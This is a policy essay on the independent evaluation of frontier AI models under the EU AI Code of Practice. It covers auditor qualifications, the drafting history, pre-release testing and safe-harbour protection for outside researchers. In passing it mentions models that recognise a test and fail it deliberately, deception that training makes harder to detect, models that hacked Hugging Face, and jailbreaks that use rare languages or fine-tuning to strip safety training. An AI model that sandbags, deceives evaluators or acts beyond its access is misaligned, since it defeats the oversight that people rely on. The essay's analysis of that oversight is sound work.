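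Reviewers still need to understand AI. Suppose the invented developer last tested a model at 2 × 10^25 training operations, so Rule 1 requires new tests at 8 × 10^25. The log of the latest training run shows 3 × 10^25. An auditor who reads only that line would conclude that computation has grown by half and no tests are due. But if the run started from a saved copy of a model that had already used 6 × 10^25 operations, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the developer has broken the rule. The arithmetic is easy, but the auditor has to know enough about training to ask where the run began.

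The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should have every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. This seems right for judging whether the work was good enough, but too strict for checking whether a developer followed its framework, since a reviewer can confirm that a committee approved a release without knowing how to train a model. Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are no more use to them than none.

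The difference also affects how definite a conclusion can be. In NTIA's *Independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, one commenter argued that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An assessor can answer yes or no when asked whether the weights were on registered machines. But a good tester asked whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen will usually give an answer with a range of uncertainty, which an accountant might hesitate to sign.

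### The bodies that could do the work

No existing type of organisation is strong at everything:

| Type of body | Testing models | Checking a company's conduct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Strong in their chosen risks | Some recent experience | Small teams |
| Government institutes | Strong, with possible access to secret information | Depends on their powers and staff | Other government priorities |
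| Accounting firms | Weak without specialist staff | Strong | Little knowledge of AI |
| Security-assessment firms | Strong on hacking and some safeguards | Strong on access and storage | Little knowledge of biology or deceptive models |
| Academics | Strong on particular questions | Weak | Limited time and secure facilities |

METR and Apollo Research are specialist evaluators. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo tests models for deception and hidden aims. Both subjects are so new that few people elsewhere have the necessary skills. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was closer to a reviewer's work because it examined what had happened at a company, but the researchers spent only 18 person-days at OpenAI.

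Governments can assess some risks that private evaluators cannot, since judging how much a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge. But a government institute with a large technical staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute, may still lack trained auditors or the right to see a developer's board minutes.

Accounting firms are in nearly the opposite position. They have many staff who know how to handle confidential records and recognise an incomplete file, and they could already check Rule 4 of the invented framework. They could also recalculate the result for Rule 2, but could not judge whether the attack prompts were any good. Security-assessment firms, which companies hire to try to break into their systems, could check Rule 3 and probably judge whether it was strict enough. Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires outside security reviews where a signatory's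 own expertise is inadequate, but it sets no qualifications for the reviewers.

Academics can contribute deep knowledge of a narrow subject, and they often invent the tests that other evaluators use. But their teaching duties make it hard to finish a test before a release date, and their professional need to publish conflicts with keeping the test confidential.

A developer therefore needs several assessors, or one that can bring in others. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to bring in multiple organisations, each with deep expertise in its own area of risk, and to let them report where their conclusions differ. Using several assessors costs more and exposes secrets to more people, but it also makes a weak assessor easier to spot if at least two examine the same risk.

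### Three applicants

The Code's criteria give clear results in some cases and strange ones in others. For example, a biosecurity expert with a doctorate and ten years in a high-security laboratory would have two of the indicative qualifications in Appendix 3.4. If she had never evaluated a model, she could not be an external evaluator on her own, because Appendix 3.5 also requires that experience, but she could join a team that has it. That is a good result because she and her colleagues would catch each other's mistakes. She would notice if a plausible set of instructions would fail in a laboratory, and they would notice if the model had refused to answer only because of how she phrased the question.

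An audit firm with no AI staff fails the final Code's expertise requirement, however good its security, so it cannot conduct the required outside evaluations. Yet a signatory could hire it for the yearly adherence assessment, because Measure 1.3 sets no qualifications for that job. The second draft was slightly stricter. It referred back to its criteria for external assessors, so the firm would have needed expertise in the relevant risks and might have had to hire a specialist. The firm should hire one anyway, or it will make mistakes like the one about the training run.

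The last applicant is a team of five excellent testers who work from a shared office. The Code calls for security protocols but does not mention premises, so the team could qualify for tests through an online interface if it stored dangerous transcripts properly. It should not keep a copy of unreleased weights in that office. For work that needs the weights, it could use a sealed environment like the one in AVERI's test of Gemini, or work at the developer's site, where it might grow too close to the staff. The team's skill is rare and someone else can supply the security, so it should not be rejected because of its office.

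### Has the AI Office recognised anyone?

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have recognised or listed any assessors, but it is working on a way to grade them. On 15 July it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the aim is to develop at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The experts responded positively but asked for clarifications, and the AI Office warned that its views may change as the field develops. In late November it was still asking whether public tiers should play any role for evaluators who work inside companies, and who could grade those evaluators.

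The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so a minimum score for each quality would fit that requirement better than a combined total. If the AI Office scored each quality out of ten and added the scores, an evaluator with 10 for skill and 2 for independence would tie with one that scored 6 on both.

The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop states that members joined by consenting when they took part in one of two earlier workshops. Membership therefore shows interest in the subject and perhaps some experience. It is not a licence, though an applicant could easily present it as a mark of approval.

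The same call states that the workshop did not cover the AI Act's scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models on its behalf. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists separate criteria for panel members: up-to-date knowledge relevant to enforcing the Act, independence from providers, impartiality and the ability to work diligently. The requirement that knowledge be up to date is useful, and the indicative qualifications in Appendix 3.4 lack it.

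### Formal accreditation

Accreditation would go further than scoring if only approved assessors could do the work. One argument for it is that most readers of an assessment cannot judge the assessor. A customer or a member of parliament who sees "independently tested" cannot tell a leading laboratory from a consultancy that ran a few public tests in an afternoon. An accrediting body could exclude the consultancy and make assessments comparable by requiring similar methods. It would also decide which assessors are competent, instead of leaving that to the developer, which may prefer a weak one.

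Other professions already rely on recognised standards. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, stresses that AI assessments need them too. The point is sound, although ACCA's members stand to gain some of the assessment work. According to Krywko, no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer.

Accrediting assessors is difficult mainly because an accrediting body needs a standard to examine people on, and assessment methods can stop working. A standard fixed in 2024 might have tested applicants on methods that assume a model cannot recognise an evaluator. Assessors would then have a reason to keep using those methods after they stopped working, because following the standard would not put their licences at risk.

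Accreditation could also leave too few assessors. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If three people spent 20 days on each of the four risks that every signatory must consider (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), evaluating one model would take 240 person-days. Ten developers that each released three such models a year would need 7,200 person-days, or about 33 people working full time. The few hundred people in the field could manage that, but only about eight of the 33 would work on each risk, and they might belong to two or three organisations. If an accrediting body rejected all but one of the organisations that can test for biological weapons, every developer would have to wait for the one that remained. A strict standard of competence, like a strict reading of independence, could therefore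 reduce testing, because signatories that find no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one.

Who writes the standard matters as well. The AI Evaluator Forum has published its own minimum conditions for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment and pending job offers. Established evaluators who write the rules on competence might also be tempted to base them on their own staff and methods. Even good rules can have little effect if the audit's scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have changed little of what employers did for this reason.

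Standards for how assessments are done carry fewer of these risks than licences for assessors. UK AISI reports that government institutes from several countries have agreed on guidance for choosing tests, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability, with specific recommendations for third-party evaluators. New assessors can follow such guidance without anyone's permission, and readers can check published reports against it.

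For now, narrow and temporary approval looks better than a general licence. The AI Office could approve a team to assess cyberattack risks but not biological ones, require a practical exam, and let the approval expire after a year or two. New teams could work under an approved team until they had a track record. Conventional accreditation is better suited to checking whether companies followed their own rules, because sampling records and interviewing staff are old methods that change slowly.

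## Outside testing during development and before release

Even an independent and competent evaluator can test a model too late. The final Code requires outside testing before a model goes on the market, but by then the company may have spent months training it and using it internally.

### Tests during training and internal use

Before release, companies mostly test their models themselves. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires light tests at the trigger points in a company's framework, but exempts them from the testing standards in Appendix 3. The company therefore doesn't have to draw out the model's full ability, give testers a minimum amount of time or involve outsiders in these tests.

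The light tests give early warning. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate more widely or deeply, and may have to bring forward the full assessment otherwise due before release. Because they take few resources, a company can run light tests often, but they must also be sensitive enough to detect dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a test with a single attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time, while a test with 20 attempts will reveal it about 88% of the time.

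The final Code lets each company decide how often to test, but the early drafts gave more guidance. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested collecting evidence at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested every two- to fourfold increase, with longer gaps early in training and shorter ones later. If a training run grows from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations with no change in methods, fourfold steps give two rounds of tests and twofold steps give four. The second draft also required extra evidence before the next milestone if a model seemed to be approaching a high risk tier.

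The final Code also relaxed the rules on internal use. Measure 6.3 of the second draft required a company to assess a model and document the results in a Model Report before deploying it "internally or externally". The final Code requires the full assessment and the Model Report only when a model goes on the market. Companies must still judge the risks acceptable before using a model themselves, but the text does not clearly require a full assessment for that judgement.

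An outside evaluation timed for a model's release can come too late, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. One of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so such an evaluation would have come after the attack.

### What outsiders miss by arriving at the end

The first draft asked whether independent experts should take part in risk assessments repeatedly, "starting before or during training". The drafters never answered directly, but later texts moved away from early involvement. The first two drafts required companies to have outside evaluators ready before training began. The second added that the evaluations should have been trialled by then, and it required companies to involve outsiders in assessments during training as well as just before deployment.

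The third draft of the Code was inconsistent about when outside assessment should happen. Its list of commitments included outside assessment before release and further testing afterwards. The detailed safety section called for outside assessment "along the entire model lifecycle" but had specific rules only for the same two periods. The final Code requires developers to search for evaluators early, but does not require the evaluators to start work during training.

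If the company saves a copy of the model at each trigger point during training, outsiders can test the copies later and see how quickly a dangerous ability grew, which would help them predict what the next model will be able to do. However, the Code does not explicitly require companies to keep these copies or hand them over.

Other evidence is harder to recover. For instance, companies train models not to deceive people, which may make deception rarer or only harder to spot. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Measure 7.3 with an example of a safeguard's limitations: training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. An evaluator who sees only the finished model and finds no deception cannot tell which happened. If she had also tested the model before that training, she would know what its deception used to look like and could search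 for subtler forms.

A model's written reasoning can also become harder for people to follow as training continues. Measure 7.5 mentions this as a change the AI Office may need to know about. An evaluator who starts at the end of training may see only the less readable reasoning.

Evaluators who are brought in late also have less influence on what the company does. If they find that a model has a dangerous hacking ability a week before launch, the model has already been at risk of theft for months, and the company has to choose between delaying the launch and relying on whatever safeguards it can add in a few days.

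Early testing also has drawbacks, because it gives more people access to an unreleased model and the model will change after the tests. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* addressed the second problem by making the time evaluators needed depend on the model's stability. A model counted as stable once its core functions, such as using tools, had stopped changing and successive versions scored about the same on general benchmarks. The final text omits this definition, so companies have less guidance on how closely the version they give evaluators should resemble the one they release.

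Companies could reduce both drawbacks by giving a small outside team limited access at the main trigger points and saving the thorough evaluation for a stable version. This would cost little compared with training, and the team would already know the model when the thorough evaluation began.

### The duty to involve outsiders in the four texts

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft called for bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators to do "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. It had no exemptions, although the drafters asked when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive. They did not define "sufficient", so a company could have claimed that a few days of testing was enough.

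According to the drafters' notes in the second draft, some people then asked for stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. The drafters responded with a decision tree, which a provider would apply to each risk separately. The provider needed outside assessors in either of two situations:

- It could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
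- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the assessment required material relevant to national security.

The comparison with models already on the market favored providers. If a competitor had released a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a provider could have argued that its own model, with similar abilities and safeguards, added no further risk. Providers would have found it easier to avoid outside assessment as the models on the market became more dangerous.

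The third draft made outside assessment the default, from 2 November 2025, for every systemic risk that the provider had identified. A provider could avoid it if the model was safely derived from an earlier one, or was at least as safe as another model that met certain conditions. The drafters wrote that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the Code's safeguards had become much weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

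The final Code keeps outside testing as the default:

| Text | When outsiders are needed before release | What they do | When the provider can go ahead without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | For every model in the class | Test the model and assess risks and mitigations | No exemption stated |
| Second draft, December 2024 | If the model may add risk, or the provider lacks expertise or information | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | No qualified assessor found after a good-faith effort |
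| Third draft, March 2025 | For every identified systemic risk | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Safely derived, or similarly safe or safer, model; no qualified assessor found |
| Final Code, July 2025 | For every identified systemic risk | Model evaluations | Similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator appointed despite an early search |

A provider using the similarity exemption in the final Code compares its new model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, it must have gone on the market before the Code was published, or have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models, and for others when the provider has all the information needed to assess them fully, including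 the weights, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee a materially different way the harm could happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the new model must have no known differences from the reference model, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, that could be expected to materially raise the risk.

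These conditions are much stricter than the second draft's, but small increases from one model to the next could still add up. Suppose a reference model scores 50 on a hacking benchmark and each of the next five models scores two points more than the last. If the provider compares each model only with the previous one, it might dismiss every increase as minor. The fifth model would score 60, and outsiders would not have tested any of the five for that risk. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a full assessment of each reference model and a safety margin for measurement errors. Requiring providers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested would solve the problem more directly.

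The other exemption applies when a provider fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that this should be the only exemption, and that a provider should first have to search for four weeks. The final Code keeps the similarity exemption, but its example of an early search is a public call lasting 20 business days (four weeks). The third draft had suggested a call of at least two weeks.

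A provider without an evaluator could allow for the extra uncertainty by setting a wider safety margin. It must also justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask when the search began and whom the provider turned down. The AI Office would also need to notice if the provider had no suitable applicants because its call for evaluators was unreasonably demanding.

### One model under two tests

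Suppose the invented developer released a model in March 2026 after a full assessment and now wants to release a successor. The successor resembles the March model in some respects but is much better at hacking, about as good as a rival's model that is already on the EU market. It can also work alone for longer than any model on the market. The developer has strong in-house experts on everything except manipulation. Its duties under the second draft and the final Code would be as follows:

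| Risk | Comparison with other models | In-house expertise | Outsiders needed under the second draft? | Outsiders needed under the final Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Same as the March model | Strong | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Far above the March model, level with a rival's | Strong | Probably not | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Same as the March model | Weak | Yes | No |
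| Loss of control | More autonomous than any model on the market | Strong | Yes | Yes |

Under the second draft, the developer could have told the AI Office that its model added no cyberattack risk beyond that of its rival's model. It would have needed evidence about the safeguards as well as the scores, so the answer is only "probably not". Under the final Code, the developer has to look for outside evaluators because it does not know enough about the rival's closed model to use it as a reference, and its own March model is far less capable.

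The result for manipulation is the opposite because the drafters dropped the question about expertise. If the successor is as safe as the March model with respect to manipulation, the developer does not need independent testers, even though it has nobody who understands the risk. It still needs a qualified team to test the model, so it would probably hire someone, but that person would not have to be independent.

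The two exemptions for similar models in the table also depend on a narrow reading of each risk. A model that can work alone for longer might be better at planning a biological attack, even if it answers biology questions no better than before. If so, the developer could no longer treat it as similar to the March model when assessing weapons risk. Whoever decides this should consider how abilities might combine, because separate benchmarks for each risk could miss combined effects.

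### From risks and safeguards to model evaluations

The drafters also narrowed what outsiders do. Under Measure 17 of the first draft, independent experts might test a model, review the company's evidence, judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and examine its framework and safety report. The second draft had them carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment, and only encouraged companies to let them assess the framework and Model Reports as a whole. The third draft still required outside "risk assessments", which included model evaluations. Appendix 3.5 of the final Code requires only outside model evaluations.

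Evaluations in the final Code include tests of safeguards, so the change is smaller than it first appears. Appendix 3.3 requires testers to check whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone can get around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. How deeply they test a safeguard depends on how much the company relies on it when judging the risks acceptable. An evaluator could therefore attack the invented developer's filters and report that they stopped 930 of 1,000 prompts.

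She would not have to say whether the 95% required by Rule 2 is enough to keep the risk acceptable. That depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how much harm a successful attack could do and how many attacks the developer would detect in other ways. These questions are part of risk modelling and estimation, which the final Code leaves to the company. She also would not check whether the weights were on registered machines, because a security review covers that.

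The narrower scope has some advantages, since other people can try to reproduce the results of evaluations, and an evaluator doesn't need access to the company's business plans. But a company can draw a poor conclusion from excellent tests. If outsiders report that a model helped novices in 12% of trials, the company might call this a small risk, even though a successful attack could kill thousands of people. An outsider who reviewed the reasoning as well as the test results could object.

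The final text also makes it slightly easier for companies to disagree with outside evaluators without disclosing it. The second draft required companies to state in the Model Report where they disagreed with an assessor's conclusions or recommendations. Under the final text, they instead describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model. A company could satisfy this by writing that it "considered" the findings, unless the AI Office asked for more.

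### What evaluators must receive

Samwald and colleagues apply the same standard to outside evaluators as to a company's own testers. Depending on the risk and the type of test, both should receive:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse requests;
- the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers;
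- technical data from inside the model, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and its logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next piece of text);
- information about how the company wants the model to behave, the standing instructions it gives the model, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results;
- enough computing power to run long tests, repeat them and run several at once;
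- engineering help to find software faults and refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests.

Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards because refusals hide what a model can do. If the ordinary version refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, testers learn little about how good its answers would be. Someone who later steals the weights or finds a jailbreak could then discover an ability that nobody had measured. Evaluators also need the version meant for release to test its filters.

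Chains of thought can show why a model behaved as it did. If a model fails a hacking test, its reasoning may show whether it tried hard and got stuck or recognised the test and failed deliberately, which the score alone can't show. Data from inside the model can help when the written reasoning is misleading, but fewer evaluators know how to use it, and getting it may require access that makes the weights easier to steal.

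The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" qualify most of these requirements, so people can disagree about what they demand. The third draft required companies to provide the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous testing. The final text drops that rule but requires companies to consider the security risks of deeper access. A company could reasonably refuse to let an evaluator inspect a model's internal activity for a simple test of its biology knowledge. Refusing would be much harder to justify if the evaluator were testing whether the model hides its aims.

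The Code's 20 business days are a benchmark, not a fixed minimum, so a new method might need longer and a well-known one less. The 20 days cover designing the tests and analysing the results as well as running the tests. If an evaluator needs five days to adapt her tests and five to analyse the results, she has ten left to run them. She would have more if she received the test environment before the model was ready, as the second draft's preparation stage would have allowed.

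The second draft set a more precise target for effort. Companies were to put roughly as much work into drawing out the most dangerous abilities as into their leading research projects outside safety, with 75% of the engineering hours as a suggested indicator. The drafters removed the figure from the third draft because it did not suit many companies' size or structure and would not have been sufficient anyway. Hours are a poor measure of quality, since the less skilled groups that attacked GPT-5.3-Codex spent longer than the others and found less.

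Limited access may be a bigger problem than limited time. The Future of Life Institute observed that outside evaluators usually work only through an interface. If so, many get less than the deepest access the Code envisages. Interface access may be adequate for some tests, so this does not prove that any company has departed from the Code.

The AI Office can check what access and resources evaluators received. The company must either describe them in each Model Report or arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office when it submits the report. Direct reporting is preferable because an evaluator who had only eight days or never saw the chain of thought can say so without the company editing her account. The company must also not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, since it could use them to train the model to pass those particular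 tests.

### Delay, leaks and approval by the back door

Providers objected to compulsory outside assessment throughout the drafting. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies were still calling the outside risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft. Providers also argued that there were too few capable evaluators, that outsiders might leak trade secrets, and that companies could end up needing permission to release a model.

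Outside testing need not delay a release for long. A company can search for evaluators while it trains the model, so only the evaluation has to wait for a stable version. The benchmark of twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, roughly a quarter of the estimated gap between major models, but it also applies to the company's own testers. If both teams start on the same day, outside testing may add little time unless it finds a problem that the company has to fix.

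The drafters made several concessions to reduce companies' workload. In the third draft, they let companies skip more elaborate tests where a simple but rigorous one had ruled out a given level of risk. They also added the grace period until November 2025 in response to complaints that the field was immature. The final Code has no grace period for outside evaluations, but its exemption for companies that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one serves a similar purpose.

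Soder and Oueslati reply to the more general complaint that outside assessment would hold back innovation. They argue that small European companies building products on large AI models cannot demand safety evidence from the model's provider, as a car manufacturer can from its suppliers. If the provider does not pay for an independent assessment, each of these companies has to bear the risk or test the model itself. A single assessment paid for by the provider would be cheaper, and would cost very little compared with the millions or billions that providers spend on training.

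This is a good argument about who should pay, but it depends on smaller companies seeing the results. The final Code does not always require a public summary, so a small company may learn little except that someone tested the model.

Soder and Oueslati also point out that EU law requires outside assessment of medical devices, machinery and the largest online platforms. Syringes and boilers are easier to assess than AI models because engineers know how they fail. Online platforms are a closer comparison because their auditors had to start work while the field was still young. Soder and Oueslati accept that there are too few evaluators, but expect a firm requirement to bring in new ones. Voluntary testing would give evaluators much less certainty of finding work.

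The third draft explains that a provider may reject an evaluator who will not agree to protect its trade secrets, even if this leaves it with no evaluator. This is fair for genuine secrets, but a provider could demand an agreement so broad that it also covered the evaluator's findings, and then claim the exemption when everyone refused to sign. The AI Office could discourage this by publishing a standard confidentiality agreement and asking providers to explain any departure from it.

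The worry about permission had some basis in the first draft, which named the AI Office as a possible tester and required companies to send it safety reports before making the decisions those reports covered. Companies would also have had to specify when a release needed input or authorisation from outside bodies. In the notes to the second draft, the drafters replied that the Model Report was due only at deployment and that providers could reject an assessor's recommendations. They added in the third draft that the AI Office would not necessarily have a role in assessments before release.

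Under the final Code, evaluators cannot block a model's release. Even if they report that the model is dangerous, the provider can release it when it judges the risks acceptable and explains why. The AI Office may not see the evaluators' findings until release day or later. Letting evaluators send the AI Office any serious finding before release would give it time to ask questions without making release depend on its approval.

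## Outside testing and monitoring after release

A model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody changes its weights. The assessment before release covers the tools, safeguards and users that the developer knew about or expected, and all of these can change within weeks.

### Why an assessment goes stale

A model that only writes text can do more harm once users connect it to a web browser or let it run code. Giving it more computing power to reason before it answers can also bring out abilities that testers missed. And if the developer keeps training the model, the version people use in June may differ from the one testers saw in February.

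People also find new ways around safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outside researchers found in models already on the market. For example, some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that are rare in training data, and others used companies' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training.

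Wider use increases the risk even when the safeguards work as well as before. Suppose the invented developer's filters stop 96% of attacks. If people make 1,000 attempts a month, about 40 succeed, and if wider use raises the number of attempts to 50,000, about 2,000 succeed.

### Monitoring and Model Report updates

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor a model until they take it off the market, to find out whether its risks may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories that build the model into their own products must monitor it there. The Code also lists example methods that signatories must consider but need not adopt, such as anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), searches of malware and online forums for signs of misuse, and checks on the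 reasoning that a closed model hides from its users.

Outsiders can rarely tell how well a company monitors its models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and found that the use and impact of models after release were among the most opaque subjects. A low score means that the public has to take the company's word for how well it monitors. It is not evidence of poor monitoring, because a company could monitor carefully and publish nothing.

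A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
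- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Better tests or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give it to the AI Office. The provider must base the update on a new full risk assessment, but can reuse any parts that are still valid. Since a full assessment normally includes outside evaluations, an update can involve outside testers again.

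The six-monthly update for a provider's most capable models is due even if the provider has noticed no problem. The provider can skip it only if a model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

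The exception for unchanged models is too generous. Even if a model stays the same, attackers may have learned better methods or the number of users may have grown tenfold. The provider would still have to update the report if it had grounds to doubt the report's reasoning, but the main use of a fixed date is to make the provider look for problems it hasn't noticed. Older models can also drop out of the six-month cycle while millions of people still use them, because the duty covers only a provider's most capable models.

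### What outside evaluators receive

A company's own monitoring finds only what the company looks for. Measure 3.5 therefore also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also give evaluators access to both versions' chains of thought, where these exist. They need not give any of this access for a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer.

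The second draft of the Code took a different approach, which it called a safe harbour regime:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | Deployed versions | Most capable released version and the one with fewest safeguards, with chains of thought |
| Choice of evaluators | Open to assessors who accept the rules of engagement | By criteria that the company publishes |
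| Time to get access | 30 days from a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances | No deadline |
| Publication | Allowed after a 60-day notice period | Company can delay it by at most 30 business days, save in exceptional cases |
| Protection for good-faith testing | No legal or financial consequences | No legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions |

The final Code gives evaluators deeper access than the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the draft would have made it harder for a company to delay them. The draft's time limits were only proposed indicators of success, so a company that missed one would not automatically have broken a commitment.

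Under the final Code, a company may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or publications as long as they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
- do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
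- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure must limit any delay to publication to 30 business days from when the company learns of the findings, or about 42 calendar days, down from 60 in the second draft. The company can take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. A method for getting biological weapons advice that still works would clearly qualify, and there are good reasons not to publish one. But the Code doesn't specify who decides on an extension or how long it can last, so a company that is slow to repair its filters could keep a finding secret for months on the grounds that it has not repaired them.

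The rules on data are slightly looser than before release, when a company needs permission even to store or analyse what evaluators type. After release, it may study their results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it still may not train the model on their tests without express permission.

The company writes the criteria for choosing which researchers get access, and Measure 3.5 gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. The ban on retaliation covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the people who received access under the measure. A student who discovers a flaw through an ordinary account may therefore have no protection from retaliation.

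### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues made the main argument for protecting outside researchers in 2024. The terms of service of popular models forbade much of the testing that finds flaws, and companies could enforce them by closing a researcher's account or suing. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) described this in a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, as an implicit threat to ban people who expose safety flaws.

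Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under a copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a commitment to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to reinstate any the company suspends by mistake.

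There is some evidence that the threat discourages research, but not much. It comes largely from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who reported that people delayed their work, chose less sensitive topics or shared findings only with close contacts. As the paper acknowledges, the sample leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because people who join a campaign for safe harbours may have had worse experiences than most.

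Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who is asking about pathogens, and it cannot take back a dangerous answer.

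The paper proposes two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has managed researchers' access to Meta's social-media data. Or companies could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent review. Vetting in advance seems better for research on biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a single mistake could do great harm. Appeals should be enough for most other subjects.

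A safe harbour also does little good if researchers don't know where to send their findings. A 2025 paper led by Longpre found that the reporting of AI flaws was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts in *FLARE-AI*. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The team built a tool that sends one report to several companies and public databases at once. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they still consider safe harbours essential.

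### What companies offered in 2026

Companies have long promised not to sue people who find ordinary security flaws, such as a way into a customer database. Their promises to researchers who get a model to misbehave are less consistent. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI, for instance, chooses the members of its testing network and decides when to use them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year.

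Anthropic uses HackerOne for its bounties, but its main policy there, dated May 2026, does not offer the same protection. It covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Its safe harbour applies to people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort. Longpre and colleagues criticised very similar wording two years earlier, because a promise the company can interpret as it likes gives researchers little security. Researchers must also wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw, and the policy gives no time limit.

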